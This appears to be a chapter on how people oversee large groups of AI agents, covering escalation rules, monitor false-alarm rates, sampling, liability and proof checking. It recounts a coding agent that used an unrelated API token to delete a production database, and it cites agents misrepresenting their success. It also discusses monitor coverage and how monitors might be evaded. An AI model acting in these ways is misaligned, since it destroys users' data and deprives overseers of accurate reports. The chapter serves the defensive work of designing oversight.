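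Crane had given a routine task to Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found that some login details didn't match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. The token gave full access to Railway's controls, including volume deletion. A volume in staging had the same name as one in production, the live system. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the agent's command deleted the production database along with its backup.

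The incident took nine seconds. Crane was watching, but he understood what had happened only when he started getting texts that systems were going down. The rental firms had lost reservations and new customer sign-ups, and thirty hours later he was still working to restore service.

PocketOS had written limits. Crane says that the project included "explicit safety rules" and that the setup followed the vendors' advice. This is his side of the story, and PocketOS had after all left a powerful token where the agent could read it. But his account is strong evidence against relying on instructions alone. Any one of several technical limits would have prevented the disaster or made it much less serious:

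- If the agent had been able to read only the files for its task, it would not have found the token.
- If the token had worked only in staging, the agent could not have touched the live database.
- If Railway had delayed deletions by a day, Crane could have canceled this one.
- If PocketOS had kept a backup elsewhere, under a different login, it could have restored the data.

Ferris and Bonilla's operator had the second kind of protection, since her agents had no route to the live data.

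The engineer at the retailer may still be in Crane's position even after forbidding deletions. To find out, the engineer has to list every login and token an agent could reach, including those in old files, and look up what each one allows. A better check is to try the forbidden actions in a test copy, using only what the agents can reach. If a deletion succeeds there, the rule against it is not being enforced.

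### Who answers for the damage

At least four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, Railway accepted the command, and PocketOS set the agent to work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many hands" problem and argues that the European Union's AI Act handles it badly.

The retailer's refund agents probably don't count as high-risk, so most of the Act's duties wouldn't cover them. Even for high-risk systems, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the provider may leave some oversight measures to the company using the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige that company to carry them out. Its main duties are to appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend it when serious risks appear.

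They also object that the Act assumes people can follow a system as it works and stop or reverse its actions. A stop button helps only if somebody recognizes when to press it, and an action like the deletion at PocketOS may leave no safe state to return to.

Blycha and colleagues apply the older law of negligence, where the test is what a person knew or ought to have known. Courts generally require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and did irreversible damage are now public knowledge. So a company can't defend itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because that is part of the risk it should have foreseen. They conclude that a responsible director could not deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

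This extends cases about people and products, and a court might not accept all of it. A Canadian tribunal gave the general direction some support in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026 will test what the law expects of a developer. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

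Revoking an agent's authority may not immediately end the company's liability either. Under common law, a principal who has presented somebody as authorized can remain bound to outsiders who don't know the authority has ended. If the retailer shuts an agent out of its payment system at noon and the agent promises a customer a refund at 12:05, the retailer may have to honor the promise. The retailer should cut off the agent's email at the same time as its access to money.

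### Command responsibility and the crumple zone

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates under the commander's effective control. The crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to control the subordinates properly, and the commander must have known about the crimes or been in circumstances where he or she should have known. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to have the offenders investigated and prosecuted. The knowledge test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

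The International Criminal Court takes a commander's practical difficulties into account. In 2018, its appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

This law doesn't apply to the retailer's engineer, because a bad refund is not a war crime and an AI agent can't commit war crimes. But it is a useful model because it makes responsibility depend on control, knowledge and response together. Punishment carries over least well, and its nearest equivalents are withdrawing the agent's permissions, correcting the fault that led to the harm, and compensating the people affected.

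Responsibility can also land on someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One arguable example is the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot missile hit an American F-18. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to chains of agents just to take the liability.

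### Whether "should have known" can apply to a thousand agents

Suppose the retailer gives its engineer 1,000 agents. At the old rates they take 1.6 million actions in a shift, of which 32,000 are external and 160 do harm. In one of those 160, an agent reveals a customer's new address to an abusive former partner. The engineer's defense might run as follows:

1. A person should have known something only if a reasonable effort would have revealed it.
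2. No reasonable effort would have revealed one bad message among 32,000 external actions.

Conclusion: the engineer is not to blame for failing to know.

The defense succeeds for that particular message, but the engineer could still have known that some harm would occur. If the records show about 160 harmful actions in every shift last month, the engineer can be practically certain that today will bring more, while somebody with a single careful agent can't be. Adding agents therefore makes it harder to excuse ignorance of the total, even though ignorance of a particular mistake becomes easier to excuse.

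The engineer should also have known that this kind of harm was possible. Agents that answer questions about deliveries will eventually hear from someone who shouldn't have the address, so they should have had a limit on revealing it. If a customer complained about a similar leak at ten in the morning, the engineer had a warning. Leaving the agents running unchanged after that looks much like a commander's failure to act on a report.

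A general can't watch 15,000 soldiers, but the law doesn't accept that as an excuse. The general does, however, have officers at every level who are supposed to report crimes, and each soldier is answerable for his own crimes. Agents bear no responsibility, so all of it has to fall on people, and it can easily fall on the engineer whose name is on the dashboard.

That would be unfair if a manager chose the number of agents, refused to pay for monitoring and complained whenever work stopped. The engineer would then be the crumple zone, blamed for the manager's decisions, and the question should be what the manager ought to have known. Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that directors ought to know even about agents that staff use without approval. Groth, by contrast, decides how many agents Cindori runs, what they may do and how much of their work he reads, so he has nobody above him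 to share the blame.

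## Escalation rules: when an agent must call the human

Suppose a customer complains at ten in the morning that a stranger knows their new address. The retailer's engineer ought to act on the complaint, but it arrives in the inbox of one agent out of 50, and the engineer will hear of it only if that agent passes it on. An escalation rule specifies when an agent or a monitor must pass a matter to the overseer, and what happens until the overseer answers. (A monitor is an automated system that reviews agents' actions and can flag or block them.)

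### The four parts of a rule

A complete escalation rule has four parts:

- The trigger is the event that sets the rule off.
- The recipient is the person who has to hear about it.
- The deadline is how long that person has to answer.
- The fallback is what the agents do if nobody answers in time.

"Tell the engineer if anything looks wrong" has a recipient and a vague trigger, but no deadline or fallback. The engineer could replace it with rules like these:

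| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer reports that a stranger has their address | Engineer, by phone | 5 minutes | All agents stop giving out addresses |
| Refunds in one hour exceed three times the usual total | Engineer, by phone | 10 minutes | All refunds wait |
| A card looks stolen and the parcel is about to ship | Engineer, on screen | When the van leaves | The warehouse holds the parcel |
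| A refund claim exceeds $200 | Engineer's queue | End of the shift | The claim waits |

The deadline depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent, so the stolen-card rule uses the van's departure instead of a number of minutes. The fallback depends on which mistake would be worse. An honest customer whose parcel arrives a day late will be annoyed, but the retailer will probably never recover goods it has shipped to a thief.

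If the human doesn't respond, an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent subject only to a veto goes ahead. The engineer can choose which rule applies to each trigger.

The engineer has no deputy, so whenever they are asleep, at lunch or busy with another alert, the fallback determines what the agent does. The fallback therefore deserves at least as much thought as the escalation trigger.

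### Facts that must reach a commander at once

In the U.S. military, the short list of facts a commander needs to hear immediately is called the commander's critical information requirements. The commander personally decides which facts are critical to making decisions in time. Some, called priority intelligence requirements, concern the enemy. Others concern the commander's own side. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes these as what the commander and staff need to understand the status of the friendly force and the capabilities that support it.

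A guide for officers on the website Armchair General recommends writing each item as an if-then statement. For the company that had to keep enemy reinforcements out of a town, one item might read, "If the bridge is down and enemy soldiers are crossing upstream, then the commander must decide whether to move the reserve." The staff can then prepare a plan for that decision before the event happens.

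The guide says each item should be worded so that a radio operator who hears a report can recognize it as being on the list without further analysis. Whoever sees the item should pass it to the commander unfiltered. Armchair General also advises keeping routine questions about expected events off the list, because the answers don't lead to a decision.

All of this applies well to AI agents. For each proposed trigger, the engineer can ask what they would do differently on hearing about it. If the answer is "nothing", the item belongs in a daily summary. The rule about filtering matters most when lead agents relay reports from other agents to the engineer. Groth's top lead agent sends him a digest each morning, which is a sensible way to learn about stalled work. But if a complaint about a leaked address had to wait for the digest, the agents could keep leaking addresses for most of a day.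 Any agent that sees such a complaint should be able to alert the engineer directly.

Officers disagree about how broadly to use such a list. The Joint Staff's advice is now in its fourth edition (Joint Staff J7, *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)*, 2020). In the 2013 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff observed that most senior headquarters use their lists both to trigger prepared plans and to understand a complicated situation, and considered this broader use necessary. In *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments*, Spinuzzi found that the doctrine was ambiguous and overly complex because it had grown to serve several distinct purposes, and that commanders fighting insurgents were writing lists that contradicted it.

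A counterinsurgency may have few clear decision points, so its commanders had good reason to ask for background information as well. But a list that covers everything worth knowing soon has too many items to justify interrupting someone for each one. The retailer's engineer can avoid this by listing only what is needed for decisions and getting the general picture from summaries and samples.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

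Refineries and power stations have long used alarms to call operators for help. One guide to designing these alarms is *Alarm Systems* (4th edition, 2024), from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on this guide and an American standard to define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. This definition excludes messages that require no action.

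EEMUA recommends an average of no more than 144 alarms a day, or six an hour. The Energy Institute (2011) set its recommendations beside what plants actually had:

| | Alarms per day, on average | Standing alarms, on average | Most alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 9 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 50 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 100 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 65 | 350 |
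| Other industries | 900 | 35 | 180 |

A standing alarm is one that remains active. The averages were six to fourteen times the recommended level, and the peaks were higher. At 350 alarms in ten minutes, an operator has less than two seconds for each. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* links poor alarm management to several serious accidents, including those at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot. The figures are old, but they show how easily people add alarms when each one seems prudent on its own.

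Emerson, which sells control systems, publishes a more lenient set of limits for each operator. It sets a target of fewer than 12 alarms an hour and calls for action above 18. About 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. An operator should have no "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, and fewer than five that have been active for over a day. The ten most frequent alarms should together account for no more than about 5 percent of the total.

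These habits would help with agents too. One engineer at Anthropic complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they ask for help in an emergency. Capping high-priority alerts at 5 percent of the total would prevent this. An agent that raises the same alert on every retry is like a chattering alarm. If one badly written trigger causes a third of all alerts, an engineer can eliminate them in a few minutes by rewriting it.

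### Seven real alerts out of 87

A fixed trigger, such as a refund above $200, is easy to check in software. Many harmful actions break no fixed rule, so the engineer might also use a monitor that looks for anything suspicious. Suppose it reviews all 1,600 external actions in a shift, catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

1. Eight actions do harm, and the monitor flags 90 percent of them, which is 7.2.
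2. The other 1,592 are harmless, and the monitor flags 5 percent of them, which is 79.6.
3. The engineer gets 86.8 alerts, or about 87.
4. A shift has 480 minutes, so each alert gets 5.5 minutes.

Only one alert in 12 is real, even though the monitor judges about 95 percent of actions correctly. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to one, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than there are harmful actions.

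The two error rates therefore have very different effects on the engineer's workload:

| Monitor | Alerts per shift | Harmful actions missed | Time per alert, 50 agents | Time per alert, 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 87 | 0.8 | 5.5 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 88 | 0.1 | 5.5 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 23 | 0.8 | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

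Cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent gives the engineer almost four times as long for each alert, while catching nearly all the harmful actions does not reduce the number of alerts. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful actions. If the third monitor caught only half of the harmful actions, it would miss four in every shift.

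A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is realistic for at least one task. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for signs that the user was trying to do harm. At that false-alarm rate, it flagged 94 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high priority, and 78 percent of all those that the classifier rated potentially harmful. These figures compare the model with another automated system rather than with confirmed harm. Recognizing a harmful request is also a different task from spotting a duplicate refund, so the retailer would have to test its monitor on its own cases.

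By process industry standards, 50 agents are about as many as the engineer can handle. They produce 87 alerts in a shift, or 11 an hour, which is just inside Emerson's target and nearly twice EEMUA's recommendation. With 500 agents, the engineer would get 109 alerts an hour, or 18 every ten minutes. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. At 18 every ten minutes, the alarm flood would last the whole shift.

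The same calculation gives another estimate of the engineer's fan-out. With the 5 percent monitor, the engineer stays under six alerts an hour with up to 27 agents, and under 12 an hour with up to 55. With the 1 percent monitor, the limits are about 100 and 200 agents. But the thresholds of six and 12 alerts an hour come from control rooms, and an alert about an agent may take longer to investigate than an alarm about a pump. If each alert takes five minutes, 87 alerts fill 90 percent of the shift, well above the 70 percent at which missile operators in the Navy experiment began to do worse.

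The whole arrangement can catch at most the monitor's 90 percent, because the engineer still has to recognize the real alerts. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. An engineer who did no better would stop about one of the seven harmful actions flagged per shift. The engineer should do better, since one alert in 12 is real and there are minutes to look at each. But an engineer who dismissed every alert unread would still be right 11 times out of 12, so a busy engineer will be strongly tempted to do that.

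### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic oversees many more agents than the retailer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a proposal for AI companies to report how well they oversee the agents on their own systems. A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the company's figures for August:

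- About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on its most heavily used internal platform alone.
- Monitors covered 100 percent of agents' actions.
- They blocked 0.002 percent of actions, or one in 50,000.
- People carried out about 50 reviews a week.

Fifty reviews a week take less than five hours at 5.5 minutes each. Even at an hour each, they would need only slightly more than one full-time employee.

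Most blocked actions almost certainly stand without any human looking at them. At one block per 50,000 actions, 50 blocks a week correspond to 2.5 million actions. Split among 30,000 agents, that is 83 actions each, or 25 minutes of work at the retailer's pace. The real pace of Anthropic's agents is probably different, but if they worked at the retailer's pace around the clock, they would take about a billion actions a week and run into some 20,000 blocks. Investigating each for 5.5 minutes would take 46 people working full time.

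That design is reasonable if the monitor rarely blocks legitimate work. The retailer couldn't use it with the 5 percent monitor, which would block 80 legitimate refunds, emails and address changes each shift, with nobody to release them.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents seldom do anything wrong or that the monitors seldom notice. A monitor that let everything through would also have 100 percent coverage, with no blocks or reviews. At the retailer, blocking one action in 50,000 would stop fewer than two actions per shift, so at least six of the eight harmful ones would go ahead. Anthropic's agents do different work, and a much smaller share of their actions may be harmful. To find out, outsiders would need to know how much known misbehavior the monitors detect, and independent testers would have to try to get past the monitors. 박정환 lists both as requirements for outside verification.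 Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

### When the agent must notice its own doubt

Fixed triggers and monitors cannot cover everything an agent has read. An agent that has read all ten of a customer's emails may be the only one able to notice that the customer's claim is odd. So a rule such as "ask if you are unsure" is a natural addition.

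In principle, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of asking. If a wrong refund costs $200 and an interruption costs $4 of the engineer's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 2 percent. This works only if the agent can estimate that chance. An agent that puts it at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent will never ask, and will make mistakes at five times the maximum rate the rule was meant to allow.

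The delay a question causes also changes during the day. When 20 alerts are already waiting, one more question delays all the later ones, including any urgent ones. An agent can't account for this unless the software shows it the queue.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, because people find it hardest to follow an agent's work on complex tasks. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. An agent could ask about the color of a button and then guess which database to change. The Carnegie Mellon study of 2025 found that most coding agents had trouble telling whether a description was complete, and the rule "ask if you are unsure" relies on that judgment.

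Some agents also hide problems they have noticed. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of them. If the retailer's agents did so at the same rate, with one session each per shift, then on an average day the engineer would have one agent that reported all was well instead of calling for help.

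A fixed trigger is safer than the agent's judgment for actions that are easy to identify and could do serious harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company found that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. A rule that every such form must wait for a person would apply whether or not the agent thought the form was sensitive.

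The engineer can also have the software ask the agent about its doubts instead of waiting for the agent to raise them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues did something similar by adding a short request for an assessment after each of the model's responses. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, and they found that the assessments improve as models become more capable. However, a model that misunderstood the refund policy while doing the work may misunderstand it in the same way while assessing the work.

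Even when an agent asks at the right time, the human may not answer independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with it 86 percent of the time. Because the choice was random, the options' merits can't explain such frequent agreement. The analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes, since many such decisions have more than one reasonable answer, but an overseer who adopts whatever the agent suggests adds little to the decision.

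An agent's questions to the engineer should set out the options and the evidence for each, without a recommendation, at least until the engineer has chosen. For example, the agent should ask "The bank's record shows a payment of $40 on Monday and the customer denies receiving it. Refund again, or ask the bank to trace it?" rather than "I plan to refund this customer again. OK?" Neutral questions take longer to answer, which is another reason for agents to ask few questions.

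### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed what can happen when a whole fleet requests help at once. It cut power to nearly a third of the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

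Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and occasionally ask the company's human "fleet response" team to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion on already jammed streets.

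A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that the waiting robotaxis were also blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars before others, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, judged that this was apparently an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who ran the drone and missile experiments, believes the episode highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

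Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and it reports that they worked well in smaller outages. The company has since grown, and it acknowledged that it had to adapt the procedure to its current scale. A trigger that is sensible for a small fleet can overwhelm the people overseeing a large one.

#### Why the average is misleading

The figures in this example are invented because Waymo's account doesn't give the number of remote staff on duty or the number of requests. Suppose 25 people support 1,000 cars, or 40 cars each. Each car sends one question an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The staff then spend 1,000 of their 1,500 available minutes each hour answering questions, so they are busy 67 percent of the time, which looks comfortable.

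Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can answer 25 requests a minute, so they take 40 minutes to get through all 1,000 cars. In that time, each car drives for 10 minutes, gets help for one minute and stands still for 29, quite possibly in an intersection.

If the power is out for ten hours a year, these extra questions raise the staff's average workload by less than a tenth of a percent, so a manager who looked only at the average would see nothing wrong with 40 cars per person. To keep the cars moving during the outage, the company would need at least 100 people on duty instead of 25, and most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the year.

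The questions came together because they had a common cause. Many things can make AI agents ask for help at the same time, because they use the same model, the same instructions and often the same outside services. Suppose the bank's record goes down and all 50 of the retailer's agents ask the engineer what to do. At three minutes each, the last one gets its answer after two and a half hours. If this happens once every 20 shifts, the average rises from 87 alerts per shift to just under 90, so the problem again doesn't show up in the average.

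#### What helps when everyone asks at once

Waymo's main remedy was to send all its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This prevents many of the questions the cars would otherwise send to humans, but it also removes some human checks. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes, which Waymo doesn't report.

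The retailer's software could combine the 50 questions about the bank's record into one alert showing how many agents have the same problem. The engineer could then give all of those agents one answer, provided the cases really are alike.

A good fallback also has to work when all the agents use it at the same time. Autonomous vehicles generally stop when they can't handle a situation, and one stopped car is a nuisance, but dozens can block a fire engine. Similarly, an agent that halts halfway through a change to the order database can leave it locked, so that no other agent can use it. The fallback should have the agent undo or finish the change before waiting, much as Waymo had its cars pull over.

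Waymo's cars asked for help, but a shared fault may also produce no questions. If all 50 agents misread the refund policy in the same way and none flags any uncertainty, the queue stays empty while they pay out money. To catch this, the engineer needs triggers based on the whole group, such as refunds in one hour exceeding three times the usual total. Each of 400 refunds for storm-delayed parcels might look fine alone, but their total would set off that trigger early.

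### From the alert to the stop

In an incident OpenAI reported in September 2026, people saw the alert within about 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. An alert is useful only if it reaches someone with clear authority to act on it. Otherwise the agents keep working while the person who saw it looks for a manager.

In two and a half hours, the retailer's 50 agents take 500 external actions, and 500 agents would take 5,000. Usually two or three of every 500 actions do harm, but that rate is a poor guide just after an alert.

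The engineer should be able to stop the agents without asking anyone. The retailer can safely give the same power to people who know much less about the agents, such as the manager of the night warehouse, because a needless stop only delays some refunds and leaves the software idle for an hour. Restarting the agents is riskier and should need the engineer's consent. Letting people stop one kind of action, such as all refunds, also helps, because they hesitate to press a button that shuts down the whole business. If an employer reprimands someone for a false alarm, the next person will wait for more evidence before stopping the agents.

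The retailer can measure the delay by sending an unannounced false alert and timing how long the last agent takes to stop. It should run this test at three in the morning as well as at noon. If the night test takes 40 minutes, a five-minute deadline in the rules is unrealistic at that hour, and the software has to carry out the fallback without waiting for anyone.

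## Checking results and samples instead of every action

Under the escalation rules, the engineer sees only the actions that set off a trigger or that a monitor flags as suspicious. At the retailer, that means 87 alerts from 1,600 external actions, and the engineer sees nothing of the other 1,513. To check those, the engineer can look at what the agents produced, such as the state of the order database at the end of the shift, or read a random sample of what they did. Following every step is impossible when the agents write ten times more than a person can read. Either kind of check can take much less time, though how much less depends on the work.

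### How hard a result is to check

A program can check some results completely. For example, it can compare every refund with the bank's record and list the orders that the retailer refunded twice, almost as easily for 60,000 refunds as for 600. Programmers also use test suites, which run software many times and compare its output with the right answers, but only for the cases that somebody thought to include.

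An expert can judge some other results faster than anyone could produce them. After Carlini's agents spent two weeks writing a C compiler, Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) highlights Lattner's point that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates coding. A test suite can't assess whether a design is good. But experts are scarce, and each of 50 compilers would need its own review.

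Some results can't be judged by the end of a shift. If the retailer's agents write a new apology email, it may take months to learn whether the customers who received it come back. The engineer can send it to 200 customers first and wait to see whether they return.

### One theorem, two teams of agents

A clear example of machine checking comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Proofs of it are very hard for people to check. Anthropic recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before one of them found a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

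To formalize a proof is to rewrite it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The rewriting is the hard part, because proofs written for people skip steps that seem obvious and rely on centuries of earlier work. Anthropic's agents have now formalized Fermat's Last Theorem twice:

| | Published in September 2026 | Published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead agent and 999 helpers |
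| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About one-seventh of that |
| What people supplied beforehand | The theorem in one line of Lean, and a platform for sharing the work | 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results already proved |
| What people supplied during the work | Occasional priorities and encouragement | No steering |

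Tianyi Peng led the September formalization on Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had designed. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. Prove2Me kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could see what was ready to prove. Peng gave the agents brief instructions, such as to get a theorem of the mathematician Barry Mazur done soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, though the agents built on Lean's library and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

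The agents made many mistakes. One approved a statement after wrongly canceling a term, then posted a correction when another agent objected. An error like this can waste hours, but Lean rejects any proof that contains one, so nobody had to watch for them.

In November, the agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to set priorities. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the lead agent split up the problem and the helpers used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The software also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left. The lack of steering is a little less impressive than it sounds, since 59 of the 60 statements were milestones on the way to the theorem, whereas the agents in September had only the theorem itself.

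### What the machines checked

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved when the last piece of the September proof was finished. But the platform had compiled each piece separately, so this didn't confirm that the whole proof was correct. When a colleague asked in the team's chat whether the theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that this was still "pending the independent re-check".

The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 intermediate theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single project. That build fails if any step is missing or if the proof relies on anything except the three standard axioms that Lean's library uses. One outside tool then confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement. Another, an independent version of Lean's core, accepted every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project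 to formalize the theorem, also compiled the code and ran the first tool, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

In November, a grader checked each proof that the agents submitted to the shared version. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. A gateway connected the machine only to the model, the shared code and the database. A classifier (an automated filter) examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor separately reviewed all the team's actions.

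Anthropic needed these precautions because checking the result doesn't show how the agents behaved. Even if some of the thousand agents had broken out of their machines, Lean would still have accepted a correct proof.

### Why this is close to the best case

For the September proof, a person only had to state the theorem correctly, in one line whose meaning mathematicians agree on. Lean then checked every step, not just a sample. A full build of the proof takes nearly six hours on a computer with 96 processor cores, but almost none of the overseer's attention, whether ten agents wrote the proof or a thousand. The agents also had no reason to do anything outside their workspaces, and a mistake wasted computing time but harmed nobody.

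Somebody still has to check the proof checker, because it can have bugs. In September 2026, researchers at a security company got Lean to accept an absurd, short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that they used a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. If the part started at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

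The bug was outside Lean's core, and Lean's developers fully fixed it within five days. A careful user would have noticed the trick, because the list of axioms behind the "proof" included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's build would have rejected the "proof" for that reason, but someone who looked only for Lean's check mark would have believed it.

The retailer's engineer has a much harder job, because a fair answer to a customer can't be defined in one line and agents that issue refunds have to act outside their workspaces. A program can check all the refunds against the bank's record, but it can't check whether 700 emails were accurate and polite, so the engineer can read a sample of them.

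### Reading one action in ten

Suppose the engineer picks 160 of the shift's 1,600 external actions at random and inspects them. Eight of the 1,600 did harm. The chance of including at least one of the eight follows in three steps:

1. The sample leaves out any particular action with a probability of 0.9.
2. It leaves out all eight harmful actions with a probability of about 0.9⁸, which is 0.43.
3. It therefore includes at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, or 57 percent.

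That chance is only slightly better than even, and it assumes that the engineer recognizes a harmful action whenever they see one. If the engineer did no better than the testers who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the chance of catching anything would fall to 10 percent. An engineer who spends two minutes on each action should do much better, but 160 inspections would then take 5 hours and 20 minutes. Adding the 3 hours and 16 minutes already spent on approvals brings the total to 8 hours and 36 minutes, which is longer than the shift.

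The agents could also be doing harm even if all 160 sampled actions are fine. If p is the share of all actions that do harm, the chance that 160 random actions are all harmless is (1 − p)¹⁶⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.9 percent. So if nearly 2 percent of the agents' actions did harm, about 30 in a shift, the engineer would still get a clean sample one time in 20. Statisticians use a shortcut: after n clean inspections, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

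Clean samples can be combined across shifts. Five clean shifts make 800 inspections, which lowers the ceiling on the error rate to about 0.4 percent. But a change such as a new model or refund policy can make the earlier samples irrelevant.

The size of the group hardly affects this calculation. With 1,000 agents and 32,000 external actions, 160 clean inspections still put the ceiling at about 1.9 percent. One person can therefore use a sample to estimate how well a very large group is doing, but the sample will miss most of the harm. On average, it includes 0.8 of the eight harmful actions by 50 agents, or 0.8 of the 160 by 1,000 agents.

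### Looking where harm is likely

The engineer can do better by inspecting a larger share of the risky actions. Suppose a program marks 200 of the 1,600 actions as risky, for example because the customer has already had a refund this month or an email contains an address. The engineer inspects 120 of these and 40 of the other 1,400, so the total is still 160.

| How the engineer chooses 160 actions | Chance of including a harmful one | Average number included |
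|---|---|---|
| All at random | 57% | 0.8 |
| By risk, if six of the eight are among the 200 | 99.7% | 3.7 |
| By risk, if none of the eight is among the 200 | 21% | 0.2 |

If the program identifies risk well, the engineer finds over four times more harm than with random sampling for the same effort, but if it misjudges risk, random sampling would have been better. The 40 ordinary actions are included to catch such mistakes, but the sample is small. Even if all 40 are harmless, about 7 percent of the ordinary actions, or around 100, could still be harmful. Concentrating on risky actions is the better way to find harm, but estimating its overall rate requires a larger random sample.

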